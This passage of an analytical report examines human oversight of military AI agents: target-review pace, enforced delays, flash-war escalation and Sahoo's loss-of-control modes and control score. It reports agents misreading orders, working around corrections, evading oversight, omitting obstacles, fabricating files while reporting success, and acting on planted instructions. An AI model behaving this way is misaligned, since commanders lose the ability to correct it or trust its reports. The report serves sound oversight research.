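Extra staff also help less when a target is about to move. LatestLY, an Indian news site, quotes General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that more than 4,000 of the targets emerged in real time and that forces "immediately addressed" them. That is about 105 a day, and some of those targets might have moved before a 30-minute review ended. The other 9,000 or so were presumably listed earlier, so officers could have studied many of them before any aircraft took off. Those targets would still have needed a short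 final check, because a building's use can change after it is photographed.

### Whether humans can verify targets at this pace

Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI helps to make (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Months earlier, a deadly strike on a school in Minab had raised doubts about the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body, lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment for what appears to be the same hearing.

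Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that AI decision support software increases the pace and scale of decisions, and that officers short of time find its recommendations hard to verify independently. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, warn that automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's answer too readily, gets worse in fast-paced operations. A reviewer in a hurry therefore has less time to look for mistakes and may also be less inclined to. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) adds that harm comes from people and software working together, so it isn't enough to ask whether software makes fewer errors than people do.

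Going by the arithmetic, a human staff may be able to keep up with 342 targets a day. But we can't tell from that, or from officials' assurances that a human approved each target, whether anyone verified them properly. The Pentagon could provide much better evidence by publishing how long reviewers spent on each file, how often they rejected one, and how both figures changed on the busiest days. The full spread of review times would help more than a median, because reviewers could have spent a long time on a few famous buildings and very little on thousands of other targets.

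Some lawmakers want to set a minimum standard. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported in July that the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Tom Barrett had introduced a bill in the House. The bill, Rep. Don Beyer's *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), would require a commander or operator, for five years, to verify any target of an autonomous or AI-enabled system with a secondary source. Nobody can do that properly in 20 seconds, so commands would have to find more reviewers or strike fewer targets. A June letter that the advocacy group ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation) helped to organise asks more broadly for a human to approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". That wording describes the aim better, but an inspector could more easily check whether somebody had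 consulted a second source.

### Whether faster analysis leaves more time

Supporters of these tools reasonably reply that fast software can give a commander more time to think. If a missile battery will move in 60 minutes and staff need 50 minutes to gather the evidence, the commander has ten minutes to judge it. If software gathers the evidence in five minutes, the commander has 55.

Software could help commanders running a campaign, who must combine a lot of information quickly to make life-and-death decisions (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025, *AI for Military Decision-Making*). In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the NSCAI, an expert commission that Congress set up, expects AI to make commanders' decisions better as well as faster. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* reports the argument that these tools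 could also reduce the mental burden on staffs.

But the commander in the example gains 45 minutes only because the battery's departure sets the deadline. If the command strikes as soon as the file is ready, the gain disappears. It also disappears if the same officers use the faster software to process ten times as many targets, because each target then gets a tenth of their attention. The officers also need the original evidence, because they learn little from spending an hour rereading a summary. An opponent that speeds up its own forces may move the battery sooner.

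Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says AI could free people's time for other work, but only "in a perfect world". American officials have mostly promised speed. Cooper praised decisions that came "faster than the enemy can react", and the Department of War says Agent Network will significantly reduce the time needed to identify a critical development and act on it. Using the time saved to act sooner may be right when a missile is about to launch, but it gives the person checking the target no extra time.

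A commander could order that the first 30 minutes software saves on each planned target go to human review, and that only time saved beyond that be used to raise the rate of strikes. Staffs should also tell the agent which deadlines are real. An invented deadline could rush the officers and, judging by Payne's crisis games, might also make the model more forceful.

### When both sides have fast systems

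Iran's forces did not set the pace at which American officers reviewed targets. Protecting review time would be harder against an opponent whose software reacted to every American move.

Suppose two opposed systems take turns making a move every 30 seconds, and a human review takes 20 minutes. The systems will make 40 moves, 20 each, before the reviewing officer reaches a first judgment, and that judgment will be about the situation as it was before those moves. If the officer then orders a halt and it takes OpenAI's 35 seconds, there is time for another move. Even a two-minute review would let four moves pass. If only one side pauses for a 20-minute review, the other can make 20 moves without an answer.

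Software can jam a radar, break into a network or redirect a sensor in 30 seconds. The first few minutes of a war could run at this pace, though a whole war couldn't, because ships and brigades are much slower. Commanders on both sides might begin their reviews with their radars already jammed.

Paul Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's first autonomous weapons policy, warns of a "flash war" in *Army of None* (2018). Automated forces might interact in ways that neither side expected and start or widen a conflict before people could step in. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that speed could also affect governments before anyone fires, because a government that fears losing a war in its first hours has a reason to strike early or to give its own machines more freedom.

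Scharre's model is the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010. US regulators traced it to a fund whose program set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program tied its selling rate to trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly traded them back and forth, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. At its lowest point that day, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%. Economists still disagree about how much of the crash the fund caused.

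A five-second pause in trading helped to end the 2010 flash crash. The futures exchange's software triggered it automatically when it detected that further orders would push the price down too far. Buyers returned when trading resumed, and prices soon recovered. Stock exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, including some at a penny a share. Regulators then introduced five-minute pauses for individual stocks that moved too sharply, and later replaced them with price limits that can also trigger a pause.

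The crash supports part of the flash war argument. Each program followed a rule that made some sense by itself, but together they produced a result that none of their owners wanted. The remedy worked because every order for those futures went through one exchange, which could stop all the traders at once. Nobody can do that in a war. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it can't switch off either side's weapons, and any of its five permanent members can veto the demand. A government that pauses alone also has to trust that its enemy won't use the pause to attack. The exchanges were also able to cancel trades after the crash, but the sinking of a ship can't be undone.

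Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. Trading programs receive each other's prices at once, while a military system has to detect a move with its sensors and interpret it, and may miss it. Leaders can also decide that a strange burst of jamming was a fault and let it pass. No flash war has happened, and few wars have begun without policymakers' approval. It is therefore hard to imagine a complete war in ten minutes, but much easier to imagine a short exchange that kills people and leaves two governments under pressure to respond.

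*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia in which armed forces used autonomous systems widely. Some players raised their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve, and the speed of the systems then led to inadvertent escalation. The researchers also concluded that machines might be worse than people at understanding signals, especially an opponent's signals of wanting to de-escalate.

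The game is weak evidence about how often this would happen, because human players had to imagine what the machines would do. But it exposed a problem that the market comparison misses. Unlike a trader, who gains nothing by announcing that nobody is watching the program, a government may automate its threats to make them credible. It then gives up the time it would need to correct a mistake.

### The Patriot shootdowns

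Two accidents in the 2003 Iraq war provide better evidence about quick decisions. Both involved Patriot, an American air-defence system that can fire automatically or wait for an operator's approval.

On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile attacking the battery's radar. A person had about a minute to decide, and approved the shot. The Tornado's friendly identification signal had probably failed, and the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators had a poor picture of what else was in the sky. British investigators concluded that if the operators had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

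On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. In Scharre's account, a false track that looked like an incoming ballistic missile appeared on the battery's screens, and an officer ordered the launchers to be ready. The officer had only meant to prepare, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Army ran Patriot largely automatically and trained its operators to trust the software. It recommended giving the operators more control.

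In the Tornado case, a human was in the loop, as many policies require, and approved the machine's mistake. A longer delay would probably have saved the aircraft, but in that minute the operators believed that waiting might get them killed. Better communications might have shown them that it was safe to wait. In the F/A-18 case, a longer time limit would have made no difference unless the officer had known that readying the system would also remove the last chance to refuse the engagement.

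Patriot also had a much narrower job than an AI agent. It had to recognise a few kinds of flying object and decide whether they were a threat. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns against extending automated targeting from such limited air-defence tasks to ground combat and cities, because developers train modern AI systems instead of programming them, and nobody can reliably predict how these systems will behave in conditions unlike their training.

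### Enforced delays

The simplest protection is to lock the approval button for a set time. For a planned strike on a building, the software could refuse to accept an approval until 30 minutes after the reviewer opens the original evidence. If the clock started when the agent sent the file, the file could sit in a queue for 29 minutes, and the lock would guarantee only one minute of review.

A lock removes the benefit of rushing and obliges the command to find enough reviewers before it raises the number of targets, though a bored reviewer may still wait for the lock to open without thinking about the decision. For a target that is about to move, two named officers could agree to shorten the delay and record the reason. If they do this for most targets, the exception has become routine and the command should review its staffing.

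Delays also suit some of an agent's less dramatic actions. In the strait, a new flight towards foreign warships could wait 15 minutes in a visible queue. The command must decide what happens if nobody responds. If silence counts as consent, a busy watch will let flights through unchecked. OpenAI's rule from August is safer, because a training run stops unless staff can show in time that the alarm was false. But false alarms will then stop useful work, and a commander who loses surveillance every few hours will want to switch the rule off. It therefore makes sense to apply such a rule only to actions that another government might notice.

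### Pauses at set thresholds

Regular checkpoints would usually come too late to catch a fast exchange, so it calls for something like the stock market's trading halts. An agent could lose its authority to start new actions after six moves and countermoves within ten minutes, or at the first sign of damage on either side. In the example with a move every 30 seconds, the agent would stop after three minutes, and an officer would have six moves to understand instead of 40.

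Like the cap on kinds of pressure, the pause has to cover every agent in the area. Otherwise, one agent might stop while another carries on and treats the first agent's silence as new information. Stock markets had a similar problem on 24 August 2015, when nearly 1,300 automatic halts in individual shares and funds made it hard for traders to work out what some funds were worth, and probably added to the confusion.

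An opponent that knows the threshold can exploit it, for example by making five moves, waiting, and then making five more. But if the threshold is secret, a rival who doesn't expect a pause may mistake the sudden quiet for preparation. Governments could tell each other that their systems will pause for human review but keep the exact thresholds secret. This wouldn't force a rival to stop, as a stock exchange can when it halts all trading, but it would give the rival some reason to wait.

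### Defence that a human authorises in advance

When a missile is close, there is no time to pause for a human decision. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second and first detected 25 kilometres away arrives in about 83 seconds, so even a one-minute decision would leave only about 23 seconds to shoot it down. The human has to decide earlier, by switching on an automatic defence and setting its limits.

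For a ship in the strait, the permission might cover only fast objects within 25 kilometres that are on course to hit the ship. It could lapse after an hour unless the captain renewed it. It could exclude the routes that friendly and civilian aircraft use, and require a second sensor to confirm the track if there is time. The Tornado met its battery's definition of a threat, so a narrow definition alone is not enough. The crew should also practise with false tracks, and every control should make clear whether it prepares a weapon or lets it fire.

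The permission should cover only shooting down the incoming missile. An automatic shot back at the launcher would turn a defence into an attack on another country's territory, and the ship doesn't need that shot to survive the first missile. A mobile launcher may drive away or fire again during the review, but the commander can use that time to ask whether the government on the northern shore ordered the launch and whether it has already tried to call.

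## Supervising and correcting an agent during a long operation

Time to decide is of little use to an officer who no longer knows what the agent is doing. At the start of the 72-hour watch in the strait, the officer who types the order has as much information about the task as the agent has. By hour 40, the agent has taken thousands of steps, changed its plan and filled its memory with notes, while the officer on duty has read a few screens of summary.

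Watch changes make this worse. With four-hour watches, a 72-hour operation has 17 handovers. If each handover passed on 95% (an invented figure) of what the next officer needed to know about the plan, and nobody recovered the rest, about 42% would be left by the last watch (0.95^17). Real officers can look things up in the log, but they first have to suspect that something is missing.

### Six ways to lose control

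*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes six ways people can lose control of a military agent while it works. Each comes from an ability that makes agents useful. Sahoo, a research fellow at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, derives these six ways from how agents work and reports no real cases.

An agent may misread an order that is genuine and arrives intact, because it has to interpret plain language. An adversary can influence how it does so by planting false reports or hidden instructions in what the agent reads. For example, an agent told to "keep the strait open" might read planted reports of mines and start preparing to clear a channel, which it was not ordered to do.

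Civilian agents are well documented misreading instructions, as when the Amazon agent deleted a whole service in order to upgrade it. Reviewing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz found that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that mission creep is common. This is one reviewer's judgment, not a measurement. Richard and colleagues also cite experiments in which agents gradually moved away from their assigned goals under pressure or in long sessions.

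Correcting an agent may change very little, because a capable planner can fit the correction into its old plan when it replans. For example, an officer might order an agent to stop concentrating on the northern shore. The agent confirms the order, moves two of its ten sensors south and otherwise carries on as before, because its plan is still based on mines coming from the north.

The evidence on correcting agents during long operations is partial. Richard and colleagues describe tests in which agents completed many tasks but adapted slowly, or repeated work, after their goal changed midway. There is no public record of a military agent confirming an order and then working around it.

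The next failure Sahoo describes concerns an agent's beliefs, the conclusions it has stored and works from. Suppose the officer learns, and tells the agent, that the fishing boats stayed in port because of a holiday. The agent already has twenty notes pointing to minelaying, all derived from the first, and it weighs the officer's single message against them.

Researchers have seen a milder version of this in memory tests, where agents acted on an old fact even when they had the updated one. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that OpenAI concedes in its launch material for GPT-6 Astra that the model still sometimes tries to evade human oversight. But evading oversight differs from holding a mistaken belief, so neither finding shows that an agent would resist an officer's explicit correction. An agent that disagrees with an officer may also be right. Sahoo wants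 it to flag the disagreement, show its evidence and then obey an explicit override, unless obeying would break a built-in safety limit.

Small acts can also add up to a loss that nobody can undo. The agent in the strait might give up a satellite pass over the southern port, send its only spare drone north and release an allied patrol boat that had been watching the south. Each act is minor and within the agent's permissions, but together they leave the port unwatched for a day, and no later order can recover the missed surveillance. Human staffs make this mistake too, so there is little reason to doubt that agents could. But the best-known cases of irreversible damage by agents involve a single large act, usually a deletion, and nobody knows how common gradual damage is.

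The officer's picture of the agent may be out of date, leading the officer to make a correction that would have been sensible earlier but no longer is. For example, an officer might order a drone back to its old station, unaware that the agent has since sent another drone there and left a gap elsewhere. This failure has the strongest evidence because researchers have studied people supervising automation for decades.

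Loss of control may spread through a group of agents. For example, an adversary might feed false positions to one drone in a formation, causing it to behave strangely. The others might then treat it as a threat and give less weight to outside instructions, which would make them look strange too and set off more defensive reactions. The commander could lose control of the formation even though each drone's response makes sense by itself.

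That whole chain of events is conjecture, but researchers have observed parts of it. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread from agent to agent, and OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found a way to exchange messages. Richard and colleagues note that an error can seem more authoritative each time an agent passes it on. Whether it grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself, so a military command can reduce the danger by limiting which agents may build on each other's conclusions.

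### What long watches do to people

Richard and colleagues list what a supervisor needs: an understanding of what the system is doing and will probably do next, a sense of where it performs badly, the authority to intervene, and enough time. They leave it to future research to assess whether anyone can meet these conditions with agents, but the many studies of older automation they summarise had discouraging results.

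More automation usually improves routine performance and reduces workload, but it also leaves operators less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation fails. People who only monitor a system notice failures later, take in information more passively and need time to work out what is happening before they can act. When people supervised remote vehicles or several objects at once, the time available was one of the strongest predictors of whether they took over successfully. It often mattered more than experience, so a command can't rely on experienced operators to make up for a short warning.

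Attention also fades quickly. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth, working for the Royal Air Force, asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report every double jump. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. An officer watching an agent has a more interesting job, but the signals are harder to spot because a bad change of plan may look much like a good one.

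As a system makes fewer mistakes, operators pay less attention to it and are less ready for the next mistake. Explanations from the system can help, but Richard and colleagues report that explanations sometimes increase over-reliance, especially when they only make an answer sound more plausible.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured how readily people defer to advice. About 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some or all of the identifying features hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

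Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. That figure understates their deference, because random advice on a two-way choice should agree with a person's first answer about half the time. If participants switched almost only when the adviser disagreed, they switched in about 46% of disagreements.

When Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, people switched their answers most often to follow the human, but they switched more often for the AI when the adviser was described as still in testing and training. A watch officer who hears only that an agent "passed rigorous testing" may therefore defer to it too much, and would learn more from a list of the tasks it failed.

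The experiment is a limited guide to a three-day watch. The participants were members of the public, each decision took seconds, and nobody would die if they were wrong. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so taking advice was often reasonable. Horowitz and Kahn cite other research in which people blamed themselves for errors and came to rely on an AI that was performing poorly. An officer could develop the same habit over several watches after overriding the agent once, turning out to be wrong and hesitating the next time.

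### Approval and handover

Approvals can become routine without anyone deciding that they should. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, a system continually reassigns units, and the number of proposals an officer must review depends on how fast the system produces them. Officers have the least time for each proposal when the fighting is most intense. The researchers note that approval rates rise both when a system gets better and when officers stop checking, so a high rate alone is weak evidence of either. They recommend recording every rejection and the reason for it.

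Suppose 2% of an agent's proposals are bad, independently of one another, and an officer approves 200 in a row. The chance that the officer has approved at least one bad proposal is 1 − 0.98^200, or more than 98%. The actual rate of bad proposals isn't known in advance, so a second officer would have to estimate it by rechecking a random sample of proposals against the original evidence.

Shift changes are dangerous even without AI. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night shift didn't know this and started the pump, and the resulting leak led to explosions and fires that killed 167 people.

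If an agent doesn't label its inferences at handover, the relieving officer may take "possible preparation for minelaying" as something a sensor detected. Two officers who have read only the agent's reports can't correct this mistake for each other, and may repeat it when they talk.

The agent can also lose information during a long operation, much as people can at a shift change. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so in long sessions many agents summarise their earlier work to make room. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can leave out details such as why a fix failed. In its coding tool, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes that remain available when the working text fills up. These should preserve more detail, but the agent still chooses what to write down.

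### Status reports that leave things out

Most officers will follow a long task through the agent's own reports, which can mislead in ways a tired reader won't notice. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) relays the findings that the two new models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that added instructions in its coding agent substantially reduced the omissions.

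An omission like this could matter a great deal in the strait. If a satellite image never arrives and the agent reports "no unusual activity in the south", the report may be literally true, because the agent found none, but the officer will still read it as evidence that someone checked the area.

Some agents invent material they cannot obtain. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested agents on 200 simple reading, writing and searching tasks with obstacles such as a broken download tool. Some agents made up the contents of the file they could not download, saved the fake file and reported success. An invented image report would be worse than a missing one, because later steps would use it as evidence.

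Ordinary software already handles every tool call, so it can list the calls that failed, the sensors that sent nothing and the coverage the agent gave up. The officer should see this list above the agent's own summary. The list won't reveal a bad inference from good data, but it makes a failed search much harder for the agent to hide.

### The Control Quality Score

Sahoo argues that control isn't something a force either has or lacks. It rises and falls during a mission, so commanders should measure it as they go. Sahoo's Control Quality Score combines six measures, one for each failure. Each measure runs from 0 to 1:

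- **Understanding of orders** is 1 minus the average distance between what operators meant and what the agent took them to mean.
- **Effect of corrections** is the actual change in behaviour divided by the intended change, then divided by a target and capped at 1.
- **Agreement on facts** starts from the largest gap between the agent's and the operator's confidence in any key judgment. The measure is 1 minus that gap divided by the largest gap allowed.
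- **Budget remaining** is 1 minus the irreversible points spent divided by the budget.
- **Freshness** is 1 minus the time since the last confirmed check-in divided by the longest time allowed.
- **Group coherence** is the share of agents that respond correctly and act in line with their last confirmed orders.

An irreversibility budget caps the total of hard-to-undo actions the agent may take before a human must authorise more. Each action uses between 0 points, for reading a database, and 1 point, for something like authorising a weapon's release.

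The overall score is the lowest of the six measures. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander checks in more often. Below 0.6, the agent may take only reversible actions and can't spend any more of its budget. Below 0.4, it can only protect itself and hold position, and a human must authorise each action. Below 0.2, it stops acting on its own and follows a fixed safe routine, such as returning to base. Software outside the agent is meant to enforce the restrictions, so the model's reasoning can't override them.

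Sahoo illustrates this with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a contested river crossing. At minute 23, an adversary feeds in false sensor data about a valuable target, and three drones accept it. At minute 28, the commander orders all of them to disregard it. Two comply. The third confirms the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the target. At minute 33, the commander resets the conclusions this drone drew from the false data and has it rebuild them from verified sources.

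| Measure | Minute 0 | Minute 23 | Minute 28 | Minute 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of orders | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Effect of corrections | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Agreement on facts | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Budget remaining | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Freshness | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Group coherence | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Overall score** | **0.92** | **0.64** | **0.58** | **0.71** |

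At minute 45, after a scheduled check-in, Sahoo gives an overall score of 0.86 and the drones return to normal operations.

### Checking the arithmetic

Each score in the table is correctly the lowest number in its column, but the 0.86 at minute 45 is inconsistent with the earlier budget measure of 0.71. A measure of 0.71 means that a drone has spent 1.45 of its 5 points. Those points are spent on irreversible actions, so the measure can't rise unless someone enlarges or renews the budget. With 1.45 points spent, a measure of 0.86 would require a budget of about 10.4 points. Sahoo's scheme allows a commander to top up a budget, but the scenario doesn't mention anyone doing so. Without a top-up, the score could be no higher than 0.71, and the drones would have stayed under closer monitoring.

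The target used to scale the correction measure also changes. At minutes 0 and 33 the measure equals the raw ratio, so the target must be 1. At minute 28 a ratio of 0.4 becomes 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. With a target of 1, the overall score at minute 28 would have been 0.40, at the bottom of its level. The commander's dashboard is supposed to warn when the correction measure falls below 0.6, so at 0.67 it would give no warning, although the drone had ignored more than half of the correction.

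The budget causes a bigger problem. Once a drone has used just over 2 of its 5 points, its budget measure falls below 0.6 and the restrictions begin, even if every other measure is perfect. It can't use the rest unless a commander steps in. Eight drones that each stopped at that point would have used about 16 points in total, or at most 24 if each drone's last act used a full point, so the shared cap of 25 would never apply.

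A force could fix this by keeping the budget separate from the score. A drone that has used half its authorised points as ordered is still under control, so it doesn't need the same response as one that ignores corrections.

Taking the lowest of the six measures is otherwise reasonable. Their average at minute 28 is 0.78, which would have hidden the drones' false belief because results on other measures were good. But the score would have been 0.58 even if the correction had worked perfectly, so Sahoo is wrong to argue that it captured the combined effect of the false belief and the weak correction.

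A more serious weakness is that the agreement measure can reward automation bias. An officer who believes whatever the agent reports will have the same confidence in every judgment as the agent. The gap between them is then zero, so the measure is a perfect 1 even though nobody is checking the agent's judgments. When the agent in the strait warned of minelaying at hour 41 and the commander believed it, this part of the score would have been very high.

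An adversary could also lower the score, for instance by planting contradictory data until the drones restrict themselves. Sahoo acknowledges this danger and suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random within approved limits. That would make the thresholds harder to exploit, but it would also make the drones harder for their operators to predict.

The score is a proposal and has not been tested in the field. Sahoo accepts that the measures need calibration and that the extra work could overload operators. Some measures would also be hard to calculate during a mission. For example, the scheme measures how well the agent understands orders by comparing its readings with meanings that a panel wrote down before deployment, but nobody will have written down the full meaning of an order given during the mission. For now, a commander would do better to show the officer the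 separate measures that software can count reliably, such as how far a correction changed what the sensors are doing, than to trust a single number.

### A supervision plan for the strait

Annett and Giordano argue that passive monitoring is not enough, and call for enforced review cycles, mandatory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds and auditable decision logs. Reviews take time from an officer's other duties. Checking in every 15 minutes, as in Sahoo's scenario, would mean 288 check-ins over 72 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 24 hours, so one officer supervising three such agents would spend all 72 hours on check-ins.

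The plan below assumes four-hour watches and would supplement the agent's written limits. Its intervals are examples that a force would need to test.

| When | What people do | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Every two hours | The watch officer reviews the agent's plan, failures and spending | Reversible actions only |
| When the agent changes a sub-goal or leaves an area uncovered | The officer accepts or reverses the change | The change waits |
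| At each change of watch | Both officers review the plan together for 30 minutes | The agent's authority runs out |
| Every 24 hours | An officer from outside the watch compares the plan with the original order | No new actions |

At each two-hour checkpoint, the officer should write down what the agent is probably doing and how likely an attempt to close the strait seems before the screen shows the agent's answers. A large gap means either that the officer's understanding is out of date or that the agent has gone wrong, and the two-minute exercise makes it harder for the officer to just adopt the agent's view. The officer then reads the software's list of failures and traces one of the agent's conclusions back to the original images or signals. Ordinary software should trigger the unscheduled checkpoints where it can, for instance when an area has had no sensor for an hour, because the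 model may not identify its own change of plan as important.

The handover sheet should record observations, the agent's inferences and the officers' opinions separately. It should also list each correction from the last watch and whether it worked. During the half-hour overlap, the agent continues its current tasks but starts no new ones.

The agent's authority should expire at the end of each watch instead of running to hour 72. The incoming officer has to renew it, and should be free to renew only part of it. An officer who doesn't understand why the drones are in the north can let the agent keep observing while taking back control of the drones' movements. Renewal could easily become another routine signature, so the officer should write a sentence explaining why the task still needs each permission.

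An agent might have 3 points to use on irreversible actions during the whole operation. Giving up a satellite pass could use half a point, and releasing an allied ship a full point. A new watch doesn't reset the total. If an officer grants more points, the screen shows them separately, so the fourth watch can see that the third has already added points twice. Fixed point values will sometimes be wrong, because the same satellite pass is worth far more on the day someone loads mines in the southern port. This is one reason for officers to review what the agent gave up as well as how many points it used.

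In the original example, this plan would have prompted a review at hour 20, when the agent gave up the southern pass. At the hour-40 handover, the minelaying note would have appeared as an inference based on three silent ships and some fishing boats in port. A phone call might then have revealed the holiday. The officer would have ordered half the northern sensors south and had the software quarantine the note, along with every later note that relied on it. Without the quarantine, the agent might soon have reached the same conclusion again. Ten minutes later, the officer would have counted the sensors that had moved, regardless of what the agent had reported.

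The officer should stop the agent if any of these things happens:

- A correction still hasn't taken effect after a second attempt.
- The agent's report leaves out a serious failure that appears in the software's log, or describes work that the log shows it never did.
- The agent looks for a way round an action that the software has blocked.
- The officer can't explain, without asking the agent, what it is doing and why.
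- No qualified officer is available to take the next watch.
- Bad data has forced people to stop another agent in the area, and nobody has checked whether the two share a source.

Stopping the agent means it starts nothing new, its drones hold position or fly home by a fixed route, and people take over the sensors. The agent's memory should be saved but not reused. If the commander restarts the agent, it should begin with the verified observations and the original order.

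The crew must be able to keep watch without the agent, or the officer will hesitate to stop it. So for one quiet hour a day, they should task the sensors and build the picture of the strait themselves. Surveillance will be slower for that hour, but the crew will find out which jobs they have forgotten how to do.

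## Assigning responsibility and investigating harm

Even a closely supervised agent may help to kill the wrong people. Someone then has to work out what happened and who should be held responsible. Long before armed forces had AI agents, two philosophers argued that there might be nobody it would be fair to blame.

### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the common view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. If a machine with fixed rules causes harm, either the maker built it badly or the operator misused it. But a machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules, so neither the maker nor the operator can know what it will do. Matthias thought society had to choose between giving up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, and accepting harms for which no human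 is responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. He argued that the programmers would not be at fault if they had warned that it might choose the wrong targets. Blaming the commander would be unfair because the machine made the choice. Nobody could meaningfully punish the machine itself. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act for themselves but cannot bear full responsibility for what they do. He concluded that armies should not use these weapons, because a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for its deaths.

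The agent in the strait fits Matthias's description fairly well, because its notes change its behaviour after testing. It is less like Sparrow's aircraft, because an officer approves any attack. That difference matters only if the officer exercises real judgment when approving, which Davidovic doubts.

### Who could answer for an agent

One reply is that commanders answer for choosing to use the machine. The political scientist Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that they bear much of the responsibility for autonomous weapons because they set the conditions in which the weapons act. An officer who knows that an agent raises a false alarm in one watch in a hundred can't predict when that will happen, but can decide whether to accept the risk. This is a good answer to Matthias, but it makes the officer responsible only for taking the risk, and an officer who took a reasonable risk deserves little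 blame. It also gets weaker during a long operation, because an officer who approved 72 hours of watching ships did not choose a different task that the agent has taken on by hour 60.

Institutions can also decide in advance who will be held responsible. In 2015 the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of high enough rank could formally accept responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Navies already do something similar. US Navy regulations call a captain's responsibility for the ship "absolute". In 2017 the destroyer *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship, killing seven sailors. The Navy removed the destroyer's captain from command, although he had been asleep in his cabin. Prosecutors later filed criminal charges against him but dropped them. The Navy could hold him accountable without proving that he had committed a crime.

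This practice is fair only if the person who accepts responsibility has the power to prevent harm. A captain trains the crew and sets the rules for waking him, but an officer who takes over an agent at a change of watch may not have chosen anything about it. Sahoo therefore spreads duties among developers, procurement agencies, commanders, national regulators and international bodies, and requires a review to determine accountability among them after any serious loss of control. But the review in Sahoo's drone example produces only technical findings, such as a compromised sensor feed and overly lenient tests, and doesn't identify anyone who should have acted differently.

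A state can answer for its forces' actions, compensate victims' families and change its procedures even if investigators never find an individual to blame. This may matter more to the families than a court-martial, but it does less to deter careless officers, because taxpayers bear the cost.

### Blame and the nearest operator

Investigators may blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She found that after an accident with an automated system, the nearest human operator often takes the blame. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

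One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the valve was shut, and early accounts blamed them for the accident. A screen that displays "correction accepted" when an agent has barely changed its behaviour could mislead a watch officer in the same way.

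The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car, in Arizona in 2018, followed a similar pattern. Prosecutors decided not to charge the developer, Uber, but the safety driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators criticised both. There was some basis for blaming the driver, who had been looking at a phone, but the company had designed a job in which people predictably stop paying attention.

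Elish studied a few well-chosen accidents, so her research doesn't show how often this happens. Military cases also suggest a different outcome, in which nobody is punished much. The Pentagon disciplined no one after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

### Command responsibility

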